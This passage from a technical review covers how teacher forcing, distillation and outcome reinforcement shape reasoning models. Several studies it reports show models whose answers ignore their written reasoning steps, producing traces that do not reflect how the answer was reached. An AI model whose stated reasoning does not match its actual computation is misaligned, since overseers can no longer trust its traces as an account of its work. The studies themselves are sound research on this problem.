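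The fixed targets can make no sense after the network's own words. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk". The network is then trained to write "walk" a second time.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) analyzes what such targets teach a network. If the first symbol of a two-symbol sequence is replaced with the network's own sample, the target for the second still comes from the real data, so it has no relation to the sample. The network then does best by predicting how often each second symbol occurs overall, whatever came first. As the share of the network's own symbols approaches 100%, the ideal network tracks its position in the sequence and ignores the preceding symbols. For smaller shares, the optimum lies between this behavior and the true distribution. Huszár grants that a network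 trained this way may recover from mistakes more often.

In the arithmetic problem, the target for the answer would still be 29 after the model had written 7 × 5 = 32. The model can reliably meet that target only by getting 29 from the question and ignoring the line it just wrote. The method therefore produces bypass, although it was meant to make the model robust to its own errors. This argument assumes unlimited data and full convergence, and Huszár suspected that training of the successful captioning networks had stopped well before convergence.

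### On-policy distillation

A strong language model can play the part of the expert that text generation lacked in 2015. It gives a probability for every next token after any opening, including one that a weaker model wrote. On-policy distillation uses this to apply DAgger's idea to traces. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, write the two kinds of distillation side by side, with S for the student, T for the teacher and s for the text so far:

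$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim T}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s))\big] \qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

Training minimises KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The teacher generates the text in the first, off-policy objective, and the student generates it in the second, on-policy objective, as in DAgger. The order of the two models in the divergence is also reversed. The off-policy objective mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher would generate, while the on-policy objective mainly penalises it for generating tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Unlike DAgger, the on-policy objective uses text from the current student only, and the teacher supplies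 a whole distribution instead of one correct action.

DAgger relies on the expert to give the right action in every state the learner reaches. Wang and colleagues argue that a teacher model often can't, because a student's flawed reasoning is as unfamiliar to the teacher as to a student trained only on perfect solutions. They call the teacher's problem reversed exposure bias, and the teacher's and student's problems together dual exposure biases. Their teachers were Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and their student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained on the teacher's traces.

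The student's next-token predictions after its own text diverged from its predictions after the teacher's text, and the divergence grew as the traces got longer. The teacher's predictions showed the same pattern. This is consistent with both models drifting into unfamiliar contexts, but two correct solutions to the same problem also grow apart in wording, so the divergence can't be read as a count of errors. The teacher also gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. This is weaker evidence because it has to happen on average with any two different models, since no other distribution can give a model's samples a higher expected log-probability than the model's own.

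Their remedy, MOTAB, lets the student write and has the teacher score each step by the average probability of its tokens. It tolerates lower scores where the teacher is uncertain. When a step scores too low, the program searches back for the point where the score dropped most sharply and has the teacher continue from just before it. The training text keeps the student's mistake, then adds a transition and the teacher's corrected continuation. Students trained by SFT on this text improved by roughly 3% on average on reasoning tasks. Teacher forcing can therefore teach a model to recover from mistakes if the training data include both mistakes and their corrections.

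### Length does not always hurt

How much of the quadratic growth is unavoidable? Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that in one setting all of it is. They consider a task with a finite set of |S| states, where the right action in one state reveals nothing about any other. After N demonstrations there will be states that the learner has never seen, and in those it can only guess. In the hardest tasks of this kind, every learner falls short of the expert by at least a constant times

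$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

This holds even if the learner can query the expert during its own N attempts, so DAgger cannot beat plain behaviour cloning in the worst case. The result is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which is strong only when recovery from mistakes is possible.

For text, |S| would be the number of possible openings, and no training set could cover more than a tiny part of them. Language models work at all because they generalise from one opening to another. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse learners that can do this, and they use the logarithmic loss, the one in teacher forcing. Let Π be the set of policies the learner could end up with, n the number of demonstrations and R the largest total reward for one attempt. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's shortfall J(expert) − J(learner) is,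 with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length H does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, then R = 1. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the expected reward falls short by at most 0.0085, whether the traces have 50 steps or 5,000. (A real network has vastly more candidate settings, so the figure only illustrates the formula.)

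The proof uses whole traces instead of single steps. The learner and the expert write the same text until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the learner's. Shifting from one path to the other therefore adds no error. The proof then counts the entire reward as lost if they disagree at all.

This is consistent with the figure of 10.9, which assumes a 1% error rate per step at every length and therefore a 39.5% chance of at least one error in 50 steps. Foster and colleagues show that enough demonstrations directly limit the chance of an error anywhere in the trace, so for a given number of demonstrations, the guaranteed maximum error rate per step falls as traces get longer. A position paper by Shen and colleagues cites this work in support of error bounds that grow faster than length, but the work's main theorem shows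 how to avoid such growth.

The result has several conditions, and reasoning models meet some of them better than others.

- **The same parameters must serve every step.** This is true of language models. If each step had its own separate policy, log |Π| would grow with H, and the dependence on length would return.
- **The total reward must stay bounded.** A single reward for the final answer satisfies this. If every step earned its own reward, the shortfall would grow in proportion to H, though still not to its square.
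- **The expert should be deterministic.** A teacher model that samples its tokens is not. With one bounded reward the guarantee remains independent of length, but the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.
- **The learner must be able to represent the expert exactly.** This is doubtful when a 4-billion-parameter student copies a teacher many times its size.

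Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine what happens when the last condition fails. They measure how many times worse a trained model is than the best model its architecture allows. For ordinary next-token prediction, this factor grows with sequence length. A more robust version of the objective can limit this growth to roughly linear, but no next-token objective can do better. Other learning methods could in principle avoid the growth altogether.

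Foster and colleagues found the same divide in their experiments. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator noticeably worse relative to the expert. In their one language task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the imitator fell further behind the expert as the strings got longer. They attribute this to the task itself, since closing a longer string requires a more complex expert. Longer mathematical problems may well be more like the brackets than like walking, because there is usually more to keep track of.

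Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of questioning the expert can beat behaviour cloning on every class of policies. This is consistent with the comparison by Piskorz and colleagues described earlier, in which distillation worked about equally well on the student's text and the teacher's. Questioning the expert can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a bad first move is easy to correct. A learner that can ask for corrections masters the task in a few episodes, while one with only demonstrations must learn the hard first move. Reasoning may sometimes be like this, since a mistake in a calculation is often easier to catch afterwards than to prevent.

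### Mistakes already on the page

The calculations so far assume that the error rate is constant until the first mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to the rate after that. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without first writing a trace. Almost every model was nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

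If accuracy per step were a constant p, a model would have an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. But accuracy per step fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn because the text was longer. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and larger models also showed it.

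A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop consists of new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from next-token training, in which the likeliest continuation of an error-filled text is more errors. If they are right, exposure bias involves more than unfamiliar text, because a model may also identify the kind of text it is continuing and produce more of it.

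Models that wrote a trace before each answer did not show the effect. This is encouraging for reasoning models, but the planted errors were in the answers to earlier turns, outside the trace. A model that can write a trace could sensibly ignore its old totals and add up all the numbers from the dictionary again. The experiment does not show how the same model treats an error in the middle of its current trace.

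### Shortest paths do not teach a model to turn back

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove a result about recovery by treating reasoning as a search through a graph. From the start, a path leads to a fork with W branches, only one of which ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of K links, and each link has L parallel edges between the same two points. They study a simple model whose next move depends only on its last one. After pre-training, it chooses evenly among all the edges at each point, including the one it just used.

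SFT then trains this model on shortest paths from the start to the end of a branch. These contain only forward moves, so the probability of continuing forward rises towards 1, while the probabilities after a backward move keep their pre-trained values. When the model reaches the end of a wrong branch, it has to go back through K links. With five parallel edges, its chance of getting back past one link is 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. If it fails, it turns round and, because it now nearly always continues forward, returns to the dead end. The expected search time is of order $WL^K$, which is exponential in the depth of the branch.

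RLVR trains the same model on paths it generates itself, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target minus a penalty for each move, so long, aimless returns from dead ends now lower the reward. At first, training can push the model toward the wrong move in the middle of a branch, because a model moving backward there may either be returning from a dead end or have turned round by accident. As forward moves become reliable, accidental turns disappear, and a model moving backward is then returning from a dead end. The model learns to keep moving backward until it reaches the fork, and the expected search time falls to order $WK$. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 links and five parallel edges, it settled at 900 moves, whereas $WL^K$ for the same graph is about 460 billion.

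If a program forbids the SFT model to make the same move twice, its search time drops to order WKL, L times that of RLVR. SFT on traces from the RLVR-trained model, dead ends included, gives the same order of search time as RLVR. The failure therefore comes from the demonstrations rather than from SFT in general. Polished textbook solutions resemble the shortest paths, while the long traces that developers now use for distillation often contain false starts and backtracking.

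The proof cannot show whether a language model's answers depend on its reasoning steps. In the model it analyzes, each move depends only on the previous move, and not even on the target named in the prompt, so the model cannot bypass its path. A language model can use the question at every step, which gives it another way to reach the answer.

### Wrong steps and ignored steps are different failures

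These theorems all limit how often a learner departs from the expert, or how much reward it loses by doing so, but not how much its answer depends on the steps. Training on correct traces fits p(y | q, t), the probability of the answer given the question and the trace, only for traces t that are correct. On these traces, the steps and the question lead to the same answer, so a model that reads 29 off its last line has exactly the same loss as one that works out 29 from the question.

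They part company once the model makes an error of its own. Suppose it writes 3 + 4 = 7 and then 7 × 5 = 32. It could go on in at least three ways:

| What the model does | Rest of the trace | Answer | Correct? | Does the answer depend on the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the error | 32 − 6 = 26 | 26 | no | yes |
| Ignores the error | 32 − 6 = 26 | 29 | yes | no |
| Repairs the error | no, 7 × 5 = 35, so 35 − 6 = 29 | 29 | yes | yes |

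Training on correct solutions gives no reason to prefer any of the three responses to a mistake. Neither does the guarantee of Foster and colleagues, which counts the whole reward as lost after the first disagreement and so holds whatever the learner does next. The guarantee can make such disagreements rare, but a researcher who tests dependence by inserting a mistake creates one every time, and even a nearly perfect imitator could then respond in any of the three ways.

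A model that ignores its reasoning steps can score higher on correct answers than one that follows them. Suppose a model writes 50 steps, has a 1% chance of error at each step, and never corrects its errors. If it follows its steps and any error makes the answer wrong, it answers correctly 60.5% of the time. Suppose a second model writes equally flawed traces but can get 90% of the answers directly from the question. It scores 90%, although 39.5% of its traces contain an error. By the standards of imitation-learning theory, the second model has lost less to compounding error, because its answers don't depend on the faulty steps.

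Developers can determine, deliberately or not, whether a model follows its written steps through the data they train it on. Traces with a wrong step and a correct answer that doesn't follow from it train the model to ignore its steps. Traces in which the mistake leads to a wrong answer train it to follow them, and traces like those from MOTAB train it to correct its mistakes in writing. When the data contain only correct steps, the outcome depends on which computation is easier for the network to learn, which is a question for experiments on bypass. Outcome reinforcement trains the model on its own wrong steps and discourages following them to a wrong answer. But if the reward depends only on whether the final answer is 29, it is the same whether the model corrected its error in writing or ignored it.

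## Why can a model that imitates correct steps learn to ignore them?

A correct worked solution is ambiguous training data, because its answer follows both from the steps and from the question. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a series of experiments on this ambiguity. (This is a different Wang from the one behind MOTAB.) They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on arithmetic problems with a single written step. The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that results wrap round like the hours on a clock and always lie between 0 and 96. One training example is

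$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96$$

The question comes first, then the step, then the answer, which is −1 before wrapping and 96 after it.

### Two rules with the same loss

As in the earlier arithmetic problem, the model could get the answer by evaluating the step or by evaluating the question. Both rules give 96, so either one, or any blend of the two, can reach zero loss on the answer. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these rules, and neither would a test on new problems, because a model using any of them would get every problem right.

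A model that evaluates the step and a model that bypasses it give different answers when someone changes the step. If 18 becomes 40, the first answers 40 − 19 = 21, while the second still answers 96.

When the training data contained no errors, the models followed the step. When Wang and colleagues replaced the first number of the step with a random one in their test problems, the answer almost always changed. They attribute this to simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to settle on the simpler of two rules that fit the data equally well. Evaluating the step is the simpler rule here because it takes one operation, while evaluating the question takes two.

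If that is right, the model should rely on whichever expression is easier to use, regardless of its position. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the two expressions, so that the model received 18 − 19 as its question and saw 2 × 9 − 19 as the step. Altering the easier expression changed the model's answers about as much as before, with an average divergence between the answer distributions before and after the edit of 26.0, against 24.7 in the usual order. Since the easier expression was now the question, this model seems to have bypassed its written step even though every training example was correct.

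### Errors in the steps can teach bypass

Real training data contain mistakes, and Wang and colleagues imitated these in two ways. Prompt noise replaces one of the two numbers being multiplied in the question with a random number. Step noise does the same to the first number of the step. The answer always comes from the original problem, so an example with step noise might be

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 40 - 19 \;\to\; 96$$

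Here the answer is right but doesn't follow from the step. Each model trained on two million examples, with prompt noise between 1% and 50% and step noise between 0.1% and 90%.

Suppose that 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps are corrupt. A model that evaluates the step will match the answer in the data about 90% of the time, and one that evaluates the question will match it about 99% of the time, so bypass now gives a lower loss. If accuracy were all that mattered, models would switch from evaluating the step to evaluating the question as soon as the steps became less reliable than the questions.

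The models switched later than that. At each level of prompt noise, they kept following their steps until the step noise passed a threshold that was higher than the prompt noise. Above that threshold, two measures of unfaithfulness rose sharply together: the share of answers that stayed the same after a random change to the step, and the share of the model's own wrong steps that it followed with a right answer. The same pattern appeared modulo 83.

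Simplicity bias would explain the delay, since a model can keep using a slightly unreliable rule if it is easier to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the questions harder, in the form (a + b) × c − d, while the last step still needed only one operation. Models then began to ignore the step only at higher levels of step noise.

Developers often clean training data by discarding traces with wrong final answers. This removes mistakes that led to a wrong answer but keeps those that didn't affect the answer, so the remaining errors closely resemble step noise. These errors push a model toward bypass, though it is unknown whether there are enough of them to matter in a large model.

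A further experiment by Wang and colleagues is less convincing. They used problems of the form (a − b) × c modulo 38 and looked separately at those where c is 0, 2 or 19, because those answers are easier to guess from the question. Editing the step changed the answers less on these problems, which they interpret as the model exploiting a shortcut. But multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever the step contains, and multiplying by 19 gives only 0 or 19. After a random edit, a model that always followed its steps would still give the same answer on about 52% of these problems, compared with 8% of problems in general. A difference between the two sets is therefore evidence of bypass only if it exceeds this gap.

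### A model can follow its steps first and drop them later

The threshold describes models at the end of training. Wang and colleagues also tested them during training, and in the run with 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the rule the model used to produce its answer changed over time.

| Phase | What decides the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format | the model is still learning where the symbols go | rising |
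| Stepwise | the step | about 90% |
| Mixed | both, with a near-random answer if they disagree | about 90% |
| Skip-step | the question | about 99% |

The model learned the easier rule first, and accuracy rose until that rule could improve it no further. The remaining loss came from examples with corrupt steps, and the model could reduce it only by learning to evaluate the question. When the question and the step disagree in these data, evaluating the question gives the right answer about eleven times as often as following the step.

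In the mixed phase, the model's predictions became less certain even as its training loss fell. It had begun to compare the two expressions and spread probability over many numbers when they disagreed. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification, which overstates it, because the model detects a conflict but never writes a correction. Spreading probability over all 97 numbers is also a poor way to handle the conflict. With 10% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the best prediction would give nearly half the probability to each of the two candidates, yet the model stayed in the mixed phase until training ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that it was stuck at a poor solution that small changes to its parameters could not easily improve. With 10% prompt noise and only 1% step noise, the model never left the stepwise phase.

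Three training sets drawn from the same distribution led to different transition times and sometimes to different final phases. A network with five layers instead of three went through the early phases quickly and was ignoring its steps after 5,000 to 10,000 of the 62,500 updates. Raising the modulus to 113 made the task harder and brought back the slower sequence of phases.

Wang and colleagues conclude that prolonged fine-tuning may reduce faithfulness by encouraging models to skip steps. Their results support this when the steps in the training data are less reliable than the questions. On clean data, the models still followed their steps at the end of training, and no loss remained that ignoring the steps could reduce.

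### Right answers with wrong traces

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse order in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, where traces and answers disagreed early in training and agreed later. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities, such as one entity's height, and on worked problems that combine those facts. In the comparison task, the model picks which of several entities has the largest or smallest value of an attribute. In the sorting task, it puts all of them in order. The trace lists the relevant values before the answer. The test problems used entities that had appeared in single facts during training but never in a worked problem.

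Their measure is the unfaithfulness gap:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{answer correct}) - P(\text{answer and trace both correct})$$

The share of problems with a right answer and a wrong trace began near zero on both tasks, rose to a peak and then shrank. With more entities to compare or sort, this share peaked higher and fell back later. Pengmei and colleagues infer that the model finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the procedure.

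The gap measures whether the steps are valid, not whether the answer depends on them, because measuring it doesn't involve editing a step to see if the answer changes. Suppose the heights of Alice, Bob and Chloe are 65, 72 and 68, and the question is who is tallest. A model that wrote all three heights correctly but took "Bob" straight from the question would not add to the gap. If it instead wrote 66 for Alice and then picked the largest number on its list, it would add to the gap, even though its answer came from the trace.

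Guessing also produces a gap. A model that picks one of three entities at random is right a third of the time, whatever its trace contains. In the sorting task, Pengmei and colleagues gave the answer partial credit for each entity in the right place, but the full sequence got credit only if everything was right. A random order of three entities therefore also earns a third of the answer credit on average. Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the peak of the gap rose with the number of entities, while chance scores fall. But it does make the height of the peak a poor estimate of how often the model used a shortcut.

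Better evidence that answers depend on the written steps comes from a task where the model had to follow a chain of relations, for example from a person to an employer, then to a city and a country. On new entities, models trained to write the intermediate links reached 100% accuracy, while models trained to answer directly scored 0%. Models evidently could not get from question to answer directly in this task, so the ones that succeeded must have used the links they wrote.

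The two studies are compatible because their training data differed. The traces in Pengmei and colleagues' data had no errors, so a model that learned to imitate them better would also give answers more consistent with its traces. In the run where Wang and colleagues saw bypass develop late, one step in ten was wrong, so the model had to rely less on the steps to imitate the answers better.

### When the revealed text gives away the next step

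Teacher forcing can also produce a model that follows the text already written and ignores the question. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces this failure to the correct earlier tokens given to the model in training, which can make the next token trivial to predict.

They demonstrate it with the path-star task. A path-star graph has a central node from which several separate arms extend, and the model must write out the arm that leads from the centre to a given goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms:

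- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives the nine connections in random order, followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. It should write 4, 8, 2, 7. The labels are assigned at random for each graph, so the model can't learn that 8 is usually a good first move.

A person would probably work backwards. Only one connection leads into 7, and it comes from 2. Only one leads into 2, and it comes from 8. The first move must therefore be to 8. But consider what the model sees during teacher forcing:

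| Path shown so far | Next node | Connections that leave the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 → 9, 4 → 8, 4 → 5 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | 8 → 2 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | 2 → 7 |

The last two rows need no plan, because the model can find the one connection that leaves the most recent node and copy its other end without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

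Once the model has learned the cheat, nearly all of its remaining loss is on the first move, where guessing among three arms gives a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. To do better, the model has to chain several backward lookups correctly. If each of $l$ lookups could use any of $|C|$ candidate operations, it has to find one chain among $|C|^l$, which is 100,000 for ten candidates and five lookups. A chain with one wrong link gives a node that is no better than a guess, so partial progress doesn't reduce the loss.

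The model could have learned the chain one link at a time from the later nodes. Predicting 2 without first seeing 8 would take one backward lookup from the goal, and predicting 8 would then take one more. But the cheat already predicts the later nodes perfectly, so training on them doesn't teach the model that first lookup.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results, in per cent, for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model from 2019. Node counts include the centre.

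| Graph | Chance | Ordinary training | Follows a random arm | Reversed path | Path hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes each | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes each | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes each | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes each | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

After ordinary training, the model fitted its training set perfectly but had only chance accuracy on new graphs. To look for the shortcut it had learned, Bachmann and Nagarajan picked an arm at random and made the first move along it themselves. The model then followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

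Both remedies worked on the short graphs. Writing the path backwards, as 7, 2, 8, 4, makes every move a single lookup. Hiding the true path behind dummy tokens during training removes the cheat, and the model then learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected from the argument. The second remedy failed on long arms, and with smaller models trained from scratch, it worked only on the simplest graph.

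In terms of faithfulness, this is the opposite of bypass, because later nodes depend almost completely on earlier ones. Every move follows an existing connection, but the decisive first move is a guess. Something similar could happen with any worked solution that states a decision before the reasons for it. For example, a textbook proof may open with a substitution that makes sense only near the end. A model could learn to derive each later line from the substitution without learning how to choose one. Its explanation would then be a rationalisation of a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan made a similar conjecture about plot twists in fiction but did not test it.

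### Why this is not exposure bias

Exposure bias does no harm until a model's own mistake gives it input unlike its training data. On the path-star task, the model fails on its first move, when it has written nothing and its input still looks just like its training data. Compounding error would also make the failure worse on longer paths, but GPT-2 Large scored 49% both on graphs with two arms of 5 nodes and on graphs with two arms of 20. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first move, a small model completed even arms of 40 nodes almost without error.

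Compounding error is the reverse case, in which the model has learned the right plan but makes mistakes carrying it out. A program that detects mistakes and backtracks could correct them. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such program can repair a model that never learned the plan. That is slightly too strong for this task, because a program could try every arm until one reached the goal. But the program would then be doing the planning, and the approach would be impractical with millions of possible first moves.

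### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Frydenlund reproduced the failure but questioned the explanation. When the model had to predict only the first move, with no later nodes and so no cheat, it still did no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan report the same result and regard it as support for their account, in which the cheat leaves the model to learn one hard token in isolation. But the cheat can't explain why that token is hard to learn in isolation.

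Part of the difficulty comes from how the graph is written down. In Frydenlund's tests, an ordinary language model solved the task in every run when the connections within each arm stayed in order and the query came before the graph. But this version allows a shortcut, because the model can find the first move by looking back a fixed number of positions from the goal. A model that reads the whole graph in both directions before writing also learned the original, fully shuffled task with teacher forcing, in 5 of 11 runs at best, but only when training batches included the same graph with different goals.

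A stronger rebuttal came a year later. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained ordinary left-to-right models on a fresh supply of graphs instead of a fixed set. The original task remained unlearnable even with nine nodes, but several small changes made it learnable:

- hiding some of the earlier nodes, or replacing them with random ones, as in scheduled sampling
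- letting the query name any node on the arm instead of always the last
- mixing graphs of different sizes
- training on branching trees and testing on plain arms.

Naming a node partway along the arm shows why these changes help. In the small graph, a query for 2 requires one backward lookup to find the first move, and a query for 7 requires two. By learning the easier query, the model learns part of the harder one. The Clever Hans cheat remains available throughout, so Frydenlund concludes that preventing it is unnecessary. The model needs training data that break the problem into smaller versions of itself.

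None of these methods kept working as the graphs grew, and results on the task vary with details that have little to do with planning. In Frydenlund's tests under the original conditions, with a fixed training set and the query after the graph, naming any node on the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes differences between published results to whether researchers generate new graphs for every batch or reuse 200,000. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that standard transformers can reach perfect accuracy if the loss also covers the description of the graph, though they need a great deal of data. The failure is still easy to reproduce without such changes, and the left-to-right baseline in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise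 Locality* (2026) stayed at chance on graphs with five arms.

The cheat seems to matter somewhat. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a related task on binary trees, where earlier nodes don't reveal later ones. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction begin to learn to plan on this task, although models trained to predict several tokens at once still do better.

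Bachmann and Nagarajan had acknowledged that this task might have workarounds. Their claim that teacher forcing creates a harmful shortcut has held up, but the broader suggestion that next-token training is unsuited to planning has not. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, and this kind of variety let the model learn the task in Frydenlund's experiments.

Changing the order of the text can also be enough. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept teacher forcing but inserted a later piece of the path before the first move in some training examples. When each arm had five nodes, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, even with 20 arms. With two arms of ten nodes each, accuracy stayed at chance when the model wrote the path directly but reached 91% when it first wrote a later piece as a subgoal. In that case the model wrote the plan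 before making the decision, and the plan evidently helped determine it.

### What carries over to large models

The ambiguity argument applies to a model of any size, because it concerns the data and the loss, but which rule the model learns may also depend on pretraining. The networks in the arithmetic experiments were trained from scratch, so the one-operation step was easier to learn. A pretrained model may already be able to answer a question without the steps, as the model in Lanham and colleagues' tests could for most grade-school science questions. For such questions, the bias towards simple rules could favour bypassing the steps from the start.

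The thresholds should not be applied to other settings, because they shifted with the difficulty of the question, and the phases behind them varied with network size and the random draw of the data. The modulo-97 task also has only about 1.8 million possible questions, fewer than the number of training examples, so learning to answer directly from the question was much more feasible than it would be for open-ended mathematics. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pengmei and colleagues tested pretrained language models.

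Bypassing the written steps may be too hard to learn when the chain of reasoning is long. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models to name the first move on star graphs without writing anything else, so a model could succeed only by looking ahead internally. Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, with no easier cases to build on. A small transformer learned to look ahead three steps but failed at four, the depth of Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest graphs. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B looked ahead five steps, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven. When models could write out the backward search before answering, they learned to look ahead 20 steps within 20 training updates.

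These limits depend on how the models learned. Models trained on shallower graphs could use the same strategy at depths up to eight, where direct training had failed. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps after training on a mix of shallow and deep graphs. Newer models may go further, and many real problems contain cues that make a full search unnecessary.

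Learning to write out steps may also make it easier for a model to do without them later. Xu and colleagues took a small transformer that had learned to write out its search and gradually removed the written steps from its training data. On graphs with two branches, it eventually looked ahead six steps internally, twice as far as the same kind of model that had never seen written steps.

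## Does rewarding only the answer make the steps matter more or less?

Outcome reinforcement trains a model on traces it wrote itself. When careful calculation leads to right answers more often than vague remarks do, training makes careful calculation more likely, which is why we might expect the steps to matter more. But the reward depends only on the answer, so training favours one kind of trace over another only if that kind raises the chance of a right answer.

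### Useful traces and idle ones

Suppose half of a model's traces for a question are useful, meaning the model works out its answer from them. The other half are idle, and the model answers directly from the question. It is right 90% of the time after a useful trace and 30% of the time after an idle one. The mean reward is 0.6, so useful traces average 0.3 above the mean and idle traces 0.3 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, 0.49. The average advantages are therefore +0.61 and −0.61, which makes useful traces more common as training proceeds.

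If the model can answer the question unaided, its success rate might be 0.95 whether the trace is useful or idle. The average advantage is then zero for both kinds of trace. With eight attempts per question, all eight succeed 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Most of the other groups contain a single failure, which follows one kind of trace or the other by chance. Updates still change the trace, but the reward gives them no consistent direction, so minor influences can determine how it changes. The penalty for moving away from the reference model tends to preserve the old style. The usual form of GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, which reinforces each token more strongly in short correct responses than in long ones.

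Even in the first case, the pressure towards useful traces may not last. These are the four kinds of response, with their advantages:

| Trace | Answer | Share of responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| useful | right | 45% | +0.82 |
| useful | wrong | 5% | −1.22 |
| idle | right | 15% | +0.82 |
| idle | wrong | 35% | −1.22 |

A quarter of the right answers follow idle traces, and training reinforces these answers as strongly as the others. The advantage applies to the answer tokens as well as the trace, so the model also learns to answer correctly after an idle trace. In terms of the factorisation at the start, training shifts p(t | q) towards useful traces while also improving p(y | q, t) for idle ones. If the success rate after idle traces rose from 0.3 to 0.8 before their share changed, the average advantage of a useful trace would drop from 0.61 to 0.14.

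Whether the steps end up mattering therefore depends on whether the model learns to write useful steps faster than it learns to do without them. It also depends on whether the model writes useful steps at all, because GRPO cannot reinforce a trace that the model never samples. If only one trace in a hundred is useful, about 8% of groups of eight will contain one.

### A theorem in favour of correct reasoning

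Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of the first case, with correct traces in place of useful ones. Let p be the probability that the model writes a correct trace, α the probability of a right answer after a correct trace, and β the probability of a right answer after an incorrect one. The mean reward is then

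$$\mu = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta$$

Subtracting this from α and from β, and dividing by the standard deviation σ, gives the average advantage of each kind of trace in a large group:

$$E[A \mid \text{correct trace}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad E[A \mid \text{incorrect trace}] = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for correct traces and negative for incorrect ones. Wen and colleagues call this condition the Logic Prior, because they expect pre-training to have given the model enough knowledge and logic to satisfy it. They conclude that GRPO makes correct traces steadily more likely, even though nobody grades the traces. The effect is strongest when correct traces are rare. In the ideal case, where α is 1 and β is 0, a correct trace has an average advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 if one trace in ten is correct.

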